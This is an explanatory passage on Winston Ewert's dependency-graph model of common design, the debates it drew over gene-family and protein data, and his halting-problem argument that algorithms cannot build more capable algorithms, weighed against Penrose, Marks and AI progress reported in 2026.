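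The graph has an obvious advantage here, since a module can be added for any awkward case. Ewert acknowledged this and penalized the graph for its added complexity. Suppose, with made-up penalties, that each loss adds 5 bits and each module adds 100. For a single gene family that requires four losses, the tree is favored because its penalty is 20 bits and the graph's is 100. If 200 families share the same odd distribution, the tree's penalty rises to 4,000 bits and the graph's stays at about 100.

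Ewert predicted that biological data and software would both fit a dependency graph better than a tree, and that data from a process of branching descent would fit a tree better, according to a passage from the paper quoted in *Sal's Flower?*, a thread on the Peaceful Science forum. He reported that the predictions held. His biological databases included UniRef-50, HomoloGene and Ensembl. The smallest margin in favour of the graph, for HomoloGene, was more than 10,000 bits, according to a passage that a supporter quoted to Swamidass (2018), the computational biologist who runs Peaceful Science. Ewert noted that statisticians commonly consider 6.6 bits, or odds of about 100 to 1, decisive.

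For UniRef-50 the margin was 111,823 bits. Swamidass replied that this was only about 1.7% of the total of some 6.3 million bits, and that the margin was large only because there was so much data. Another participant objected that bits are exponents, so even 10,000 of them mean odds of 2^10,000 to 1. The arithmetic is correct, but those odds compare only the two models. When both are simplified, a small systematic error in one of them, repeated across a whole database, is enough to produce an enormous margin. The result is strong evidence for something biologists already accepted, that gene families do not follow Ewert's tree model exactly.

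### Objections and concessions

The reception was unusually friendly. Todd Wood, a creationist who had worked on the same problem for twenty years, called Ewert's paper the most interesting he had seen in the journal for a long time, though no breakthrough (*Ewert's dependency graph paper*, 2018). He wondered whether the graph really differed from a tree with cross-links, which many evolutionary biologists already accept. He also asked what the modules are, since ancestors on an evolutionary tree were once real animals, but an "echolocation" module does not exist apart from the species that have it.

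Jones (2018) drew a bolder conclusion in *Occam's razor v. Darwin II*. He stressed that common ancestry would require the average gene family to have been lost many times, and he found the pattern of losses suspicious.

Steve Schaffner, a geneticist, pointed out that some apparent losses may be gaps in the data. If a database fails to list a gene in several species that have it, the gap counts against the tree. Such gaps are likely because genome projects differ in completeness and accuracy. In the example above, if one sequencing project handled species 2 and 7 and missed the same 200 genes in both, the analysis could infer a module that all the other species share. Schaffner said he would first find out how complete the data are, then check whether some of the missing genes are really missing. Without these basic checks, nobody can tell how much of the margin comes from biology.

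Swamidass's main objection was that Ewert had compared his model with a tree. Common descent doesn't always produce a tree. Species can hybridize, genes can pass between unrelated organisms, and an ancestral population can pass gene variants to its descendants in a pattern that doesn't match the order in which the species split. Swamidass said the best current models of descent were networks, and that Ewert's model needed to outperform those. He also suggested that large rearrangements of the genome could delete neighbouring genes together, which would look like a module. This can be tested because the genes in such a module should lie near one another on the chromosome.

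He proposed human genetic variation as a control. Everyone in the discussion agreed that humans share ancestors, yet human DNA does not fit a simple tree. If a dependency graph also fit human data better than a tree did, its success with species would be little evidence of design. Ewert thought that probably neither model was right for human data, and he did not know what to predict.

The most serious objection is that the 2018 analysis left out DNA sequences and recorded only whether a species has a gene family. The sequences of shared genes also fall into nested groups, including at sites where a mutation changes the DNA but not the protein. Descent explains this easily, since offspring inherit their parents' harmless mutations. A designer who reuses modules for their function has no obvious reason to arrange functionless differences in the same way.

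Ewert wrote that explaining exact sequences, and especially their more neutral parts, was "really key" and that "If that can't be done my proposal fails." He also said it would be invalid to argue that the dependency graph is correct because it beats the tree. He claimed only that a prediction had succeeded and that defenders of common descent should explain why. He doubted that the mechanisms Swamidass listed could explain the result, but called his own intuition "worth diddly squat" without evidence. The 2018 paper therefore presents a hypothesis with one successful prediction against a weak rival. In a later thread, *The Current Status of Ewert's Dependency Graph of Life*, a critic added that the modules were just sets of genes with the same distribution, and that nobody had shown that the genes in a module work together.

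### Echolocation and variant genetic codes

Ewert turned to protein sequences in 2023, again in *BIO-Complexity*. His program AminoGraph compares versions of one protein and treats a module as a set of amino-acid changes from a standard sequence. A module depends on another if it includes the other's changes and adds more. According to a supporter's account, *Common design on the march?* (2023), the program correctly identified whether simulated sequences were unrelated, came from a tree, or came from a dependency graph.

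He then ran AminoGraph on prestin, an inner-ear protein that mammals need for sensitive hearing. Some echolocating bats and whales share changes in prestin that their non-echolocating relatives lack. AminoGraph sorted these changes into two modules, Echolocation A and Echolocation B, and each echolocating species had one or both.

Biologists had known about the similarity for years. According to The Scientist's *Sonar links bats and whales*, Stephen Rossiter and colleagues compared prestin in toothed whales, baleen whales and 18 species of bat, and concluded that separate lineages had acquired the same changes independently (convergence). Conger (2019), in *Scientists uncover genetic similarities among species that use sound to navigate*, reported that a Stanford study of whole genomes also found identical, independently acquired changes in unrelated echolocators.

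Ewert accepts that convergence happens, for example in the virus that causes COVID-19, but considers it unlikely in mammals because their populations are small and their genomes large. Critics in the thread *Winston Ewert develops his dependency graph model further* replied that mammals have had far more time, which he had left out, and that selection on a hearing protein such as prestin can be strong. They also pointed out that prestin is a rare exception. Most proteins group bats with bats and whales with whales, and biologists call the prestin changes convergent because of that broader evidence, not to protect a preferred evolutionary tree.

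One participant, the biologist Andy Walsh, got AminoGraph running and planned to try it on simulated data. He thought its graphs resembled a history of software patches more than a set of dependencies, because the method doesn't test whether one change needs another to work. Ewert's simulations show that the program can recover a dependency graph when there is one, but they don't settle the important question of whether it also draws one when selection has produced the same changes twice on an ordinary tree.

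The 2023 paper also does not meet the condition Ewert set himself in 2018. AminoGraph reads amino acids, so it cannot detect mutations that change the DNA without changing the protein. Ewert had said his model must explain these neutral differences.

In *On the Origin of the Codes* (2024), Ewert addresses another standard argument for common ancestry, which is that nearly all organisms use the same genetic code. The code is the table that matches codons (three-letter DNA sequences) to amino acids. A few dozen variants exist, mostly in mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of cells, which have their own small genomes. Ewert proposes that a designer chose some of the variants because they suited particular organisms, and that others arose when mutations damaged the machinery that reads the code.

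Ewert offers five criteria for telling evolved codes from designed ones. A supporter listed them in *Common design vs. Common descent* (2024). Evolved codes should occur in small taxonomic groups, result from a simple mutation, belong to organisms that live inside others, affect rarely used codons, and fit a phylogenetic tree. Designed codes should tend to show the opposite traits. Ewert found that the criteria mostly agree, and he takes this as support for his framework.

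Part of that agreement could simply reflect age, which could by itself make at least three of the criteria go together. An old change to the code will usually span a large group, and the organisms that inherit it will have had more time to add further changes or reverse the first one, which makes its distribution complicated. Ewert makes a better point about ciliates, single-celled organisms that have variant codes although they have about as many genes as humans. Changing the meaning of a codon affects every gene that uses it, so such changes ought to be less likely in large genomes. Biologists are still discovering variant codes, so Ewert can apply the five criteria to cases that were unknown when he chose them.

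## The argument that an algorithm cannot build a better one, 2023–2026

In his work on simulations and genomes, Ewert asked where particular programs and genes get their information. His chapter "The Human Mind's Sophisticated Algorithm and Its Implications" argues more generally that no algorithm can build one more capable than itself. If this is true, artificial intelligence (AI) cannot keep improving itself until it surpasses people, and unguided evolution could not have produced the human mind.

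Ewert's chapter appeared in *Minding the Brain* (Menuge, Krouse and Marks, 2023) alongside essays by philosophers, neuroscientists and others on how the mind relates to the brain. He wrote it before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He explained it to Pat Flynn on the Mind Matters podcast in February 2025, and Intelligent Design the Future reran the interview in August 2026 as *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits*.

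### Problem-solving as a halting question

Ewert begins by setting aside consciousness, such as the experience of feeling cold or tasting chocolate. He had explained why in *Is the Human Mind a Computer?* (Mind Matters, 2019). He regarded computation as abstract mathematics, and the idea of a conscious quadratic formula seemed absurd to him, so he concluded that consciousness interacts with the brain's computing but is not part of it. The chapter deals only with problem-solving, by which Ewert means answering any question, from what two plus two is to whether an argument is valid.

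The separation may be less complete than his argument requires. In 2019 Ewert also argued that consciousness must influence the brain, because otherwise it would be a strange coincidence that brains produce speech and writing about consciousness. If something other than computation affects what people say, it might also affect how they solve problems.

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that requires no judgment from whoever follows it. Some algorithms never stop. In Ewert's example, "dance a jig, then go back to step one" goes on forever, while "dance a jig a thousand times" eventually ends. The halting problem is the task of deciding whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single program can do this for all programs.

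Ewert calls deciding whether a program halts the "uber task" because so many other questions reduce to it. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check the even numbers in order and stop at the first exception. It will run forever if the conjecture is true, so deciding whether it halts would settle the conjecture. Similarly, a program can work through every possible proof and stop when it finds one that leads from given premises to a given conclusion.

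Nobody had proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture when Ewert spoke to Flynn. AI systems settled several famous problems in 2026, so the conjecture may not remain an example of a question people can't answer, but Ewert's argument only requires that some such questions exist.

The translation works less well outside mathematics. Ewert's examples of problem-solving include judging whether the sun will probably rise tomorrow. A program can calculate a probability from stated assumptions, but knowing whether that program halts doesn't establish whether the assumptions fit the world, which people find out by observation.

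Ewert describes a person as a partial halting detector, which correctly decides whether some programs halt and gives no answer for the rest. He thinks this detector is itself an algorithm, because people run into the kind of limits an algorithm would. In the busy beaver game, programmers look for the largest number that a program of a given length can describe. They have found it for some very short programs but fail as the programs get longer. This is weak evidence, since any mind with limited time would eventually get stuck, whether or not it was an algorithm. Ewert argues more convincingly that people who think the mind is more than an algorithm tend to compare it with existing algorithms, when they should compare it with every possible algorithm.

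### How Ewert derives the limit

The standard proof of Turing's theorem starts with a partial halting detector, H, that is never wrong and keeps running when it cannot decide. The proof then defines a program, D, that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite of H's output. If H returns "halts", D loops forever, and if H returns "never halts", D stops. Either answer would be wrong, so H never returns one.

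Ewert infers that no detector can prove that it is never wrong. Suppose H could. It could then infer that H gives no answer about D, that D therefore waits forever, and that D never halts. But "never halts" is an answer about D, and H cannot give a correct one. Nor can H prove that a stronger detector, one that gives all of H's answers and more, is never wrong, because that would prove the same of H. This part of the argument is sound for any detector that can draw such simple inferences. Ewert overstates it when he says that no detector can tell whether it will itself halt. A detector that gives up after an hour always halts, and its programmer could include that fact among its answers, although the detector still could not answer correctly about D.

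Ewert then argues that building an AI system amounts to building a partial halting detector, and that the builder must be able to verify that the detector is correct. Since a detector can verify only weaker detectors, he concludes that an algorithm can build only weaker algorithms.

In *Programmer*, an extract from the chapter, Ewert concludes from this that AI will never match human cognitive ability and that the "singularity", in which AI systems design better AI systems until they leave people far behind, will not happen. He also concludes that natural selection did not produce the human mind, because selection is a very simple process in computational terms and could not have built such a powerful detector. In his view, something more capable than people must have built it. He argues that an infinite chain of ever more capable algorithms cannot explain the mind, so he thinks the chain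 must start with an intelligence that is not an algorithm.

### Penrose and Marks

Ewert told Flynn that Turing's theorem is well known but that the conclusion about building is "basically original to me". He acknowledged a similar argument by the physicist Roger Penrose, whose book *Shadows of the Mind* came out in 1994.

McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, restates Penrose's argument in terms of halting. Suppose an algorithm A captures all the reasoning that mathematicians use to show that programs never stop, and they know that A is never wrong. One can then construct a program that never stops but for which A gives no answer. Because the mathematicians know that A is reliable, they can see that the program never stops. A cannot reach that conclusion, so it did not capture all their reasoning. Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding is not a computation, or at least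 not one that anybody could know to be sound, and he looks to quantum effects in the brain for an explanation.

McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, found this logic convincing but harmless to AI, because mathematicians make mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and no one published the flaw in it for eleven years. The argument doesn't rule out algorithms that are "just as good, and just as fallible" as human mathematicians.

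Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found a second, more interesting argument in the book, in which a mathematician supposes that some formal system F contains all humanly accessible methods of proof, and then derives a truth that F cannot prove. According to Penrose (1996), Chalmers objected that it is contradictory for people to know that their own reasoning is sound. Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the reasoning is restricted to statements that a particular program never halts.

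Ewert draws the opposite conclusion from the same theorem. He thinks people are subject to the limit like any other algorithm, and that this shows they had a more capable maker. McDermott's objection also applies to him. Turing's theorem restricts detectors that are never wrong, and in the extract, Ewert treats the human mind as an "accurate" detector. If people are only mostly right, the theorem does not show that anything had to certify their makers or the AI systems they make.

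Marks shares Ewert's conclusion about the singularity but not his view of the mind. In *Non-Computable You* (2022), Marks argues that people do things no algorithm can. One of his examples is biting into a lemon, an experience nobody can convey to a man born without taste or smell. Marks reasons that nobody can therefore write a program that has it. In Salvo's *Cannot Compute*, he adds that AI cannot write better AI because this takes creativity, which is not computable either. If he is right about creativity, human problem-solving is not an algorithm, and Ewert's argument about its origin starts from a false premise.

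Ewert told Flynn that he probably disagrees with many of the book's other contributors about this. He does agree with Marks that consciousness is not computation, and he thinks consciousness is the strongest argument for a non-algorithmic mind.

### From "cannot certify" to "cannot build"

The claim that an algorithm can build only a less sophisticated algorithm is false if taken literally, because programs can copy themselves. The programs in Avida do this, and an exact copy is as capable as the original.

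A program can also build a better one. H never returns an answer about D, so D, which waits for that answer, never halts. Adding a line to H that returns "never halts" for D produces a detector that gives every correct answer H gives, and one more. A short program could make this change to any detector by writing the matching D and adding the line. A detector could contain that program and apply it to its own text, and its successor could do the same. If the original is never wrong, none of its successors is wrong.

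Each step adds only one fact about a program that nobody would otherwise write, so this is not a route to superintelligence. But Ewert's claim covers all algorithms, and one counterexample refutes it. He had granted the main point earlier in the interview, when he told Flynn that one can always expand a detector "by simply adding onto it" new patterns to recognize.

Turing explored this kind of extension in his 1939 paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. He started with a system of logic, added a statement that the system was reliable, did the same to the enlarged system, and continued through infinitely many stages and beyond, labelled by numbers called ordinals. He proved that, for every program that never halts, some sequence of these additions leads to a proof that it never halts. However, no mechanical rule can pick out all the valid ways of labelling the infinite stages, so the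 method does not solve the halting problem. The result supports Ewert in that no algorithm can make all the valid extensions, but it does not show that an algorithm cannot make one.

Ewert replies that the builder must know that the addition is correct. He asks how a builder who cannot evaluate the addition could know this, and says of a builder who can, "you're already that intelligent". But the builder of the improved H doesn't need to know. If H is never wrong, the addition is correct, even if nobody can prove that H is never wrong. The theorem limits what a detector can prove about itself, and building something doesn't require a proof.

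In practice, builders rely much more on testing. The program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and one of its moves puzzled experts until it turned out to be clever. Marks argues in Salvo that AlphaGo is not creative, since it only did what its makers had trained it to do. Even so, its makers built a program that played better than they did, and they didn't have to know which moves were right because they could see who won each game.

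Testing also has limits. If a detector returns "never halts" for a program that does stop, running the program long enough will expose the mistake. If it returns "halts" for a program that runs forever, waiting will never expose the mistake, because a program that is still running might stop later. Even a million correct answers don't guarantee that the next will be correct. Testing can therefore produce a detector that is right most of the time, but not one that is certain to be right, and nobody has shown that the human mind does better.

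Natural selection also works by trial. Animals that misjudge where a predator is are more likely to die, so better judgment can spread without anything verifying the changes to their brains. The halting problem does not rule out this process leading to minds that do number theory. Whether it could is a fair question, but biologists have to answer it with evidence about brains and their history. Ewert could say that the environment must then have supplied the information, but that is his older argument about simulations, and Turing's theorem doesn't strengthen it.

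### Ewert's prediction and the AI of 2026

Ewert has not dismissed AI. In the 2019 Mind Matters article *Will the Free Market Help or Hurt Us in an AI-Empowered World?*, he wrote that automation should make almost everyone better off if resources go to the right places. He suggested that people might need new voluntary institutions, such as insurance against losing their jobs to new technology, or widespread ownership of shares in the companies that own automated factories. He feared that those who benefit from the status quo would prevent people from trying these institutions.

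Before he wrote the chapter, Ewert had seen GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and realized that the technology was better than he had expected. He told Flynn that people cannot create anything more intelligent than themselves but should come closer and closer, and that ChatGPT fits this prediction. ChatGPT fits equally well with the view that AI will reach human ability and keep going, because the two predictions differ only once AI gets to about the human level.

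Flynn suggested that the arrival of the singularity would refute the argument and presumably change Ewert's mind. Ewert agreed, and added that this would be the least of his concerns. But he also holds that AI will never match people, which could turn out to be false long before any singularity. Testing that claim requires a way to compare AI with people. When two detectors each answer questions that the other cannot, neither is simply stronger, and it is not obvious how Ewert would rank them.

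Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. The result states that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix, a quantity much like the determinant, grows faster than any polynomial as the matrix grows. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. In Ewert's terms, a program that searches through all possible Lean proofs until it finds one of VP ≠ VNP eventually halts, and AI systems established this before any person did.

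Ewert could answer that a person with unlimited time could have carried out the same search. This is true, and the halting problem sets no time limit. But if time doesn't matter, his argument no longer excludes the singularity, because an AI system that did a century's research in a day would far outpace people even if they could eventually have done the same work. If time does matter, VP ≠ VNP is good evidence that AI has already passed people in at least some of mathematics. It doesn't show that AI has passed them in everything, and people built the systems that found the proofs.

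Two sets of measurements are relevant to whether AI can build better AI. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, these models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

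AI systems are therefore already helping to build more capable successors, though not yet on their own. People supervised Claude's work, and Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings from its own models. METR's tasks are mostly ones where a computer can check the answer, which is not true of much human work. Ewert could reasonably say that people are still doing the verification on which he thinks progress depends. If he is right, there should be a limit to how much of this research AI can do without them, but neither set of figures shows one so far.

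### The first designer and *Get Your Own Dirt*

Ewert told Flynn that few people had noticed the argument. *More Than Matter*, a Discovery Institute editor's 2024 review of the book in Salvo, does not mention his chapter. The reviewer reports that the contributors disagree about how mind and brain are related but all reject the view that people are purely physical. The closest thing to a critical literature on the argument is the debate about Penrose, almost thirty years before the chapter came out.

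That debate raises a problem for Ewert's first designer, which the extract describes as an intelligence "for whom the halting problem is no obstacle". Turing had imagined a similar oracle that correctly answers every halting question about ordinary programs. But Penrose points out that the contrarian trick also works on programs that can consult the oracle, so none of them can solve the halting problem for programs of that kind. By Ewert's reasoning, an intelligence with the powers of an oracle would need a still more capable maker. The first designer would therefore have to be beyond every such level, not just something other than an algorithm. Flynn thought the conclusion suggested the God of classical theism, and Ewert agreed that it points firmly in that direction.

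At the end of the interview, Ewert said he was working on a follow-up to the second edition of *The Design Inference*, called *Get Your Own Dirt*. The title comes from a joke in which scientists tell God that they can create life without him. When they pick up some dirt to start, God tells them to get their own. Ewert plans to argue that even if evolution works, it works only because the world is suited to it, so the world still needs to be explained. The book does not seem to have come out yet, and Mind Matters' collection of articles about Ewert did not mention it in May 2026. Its argument would not depend on the halting problem, since Ewert would be granting, at least for the sake of argument, that evolution could have produced the human mind.
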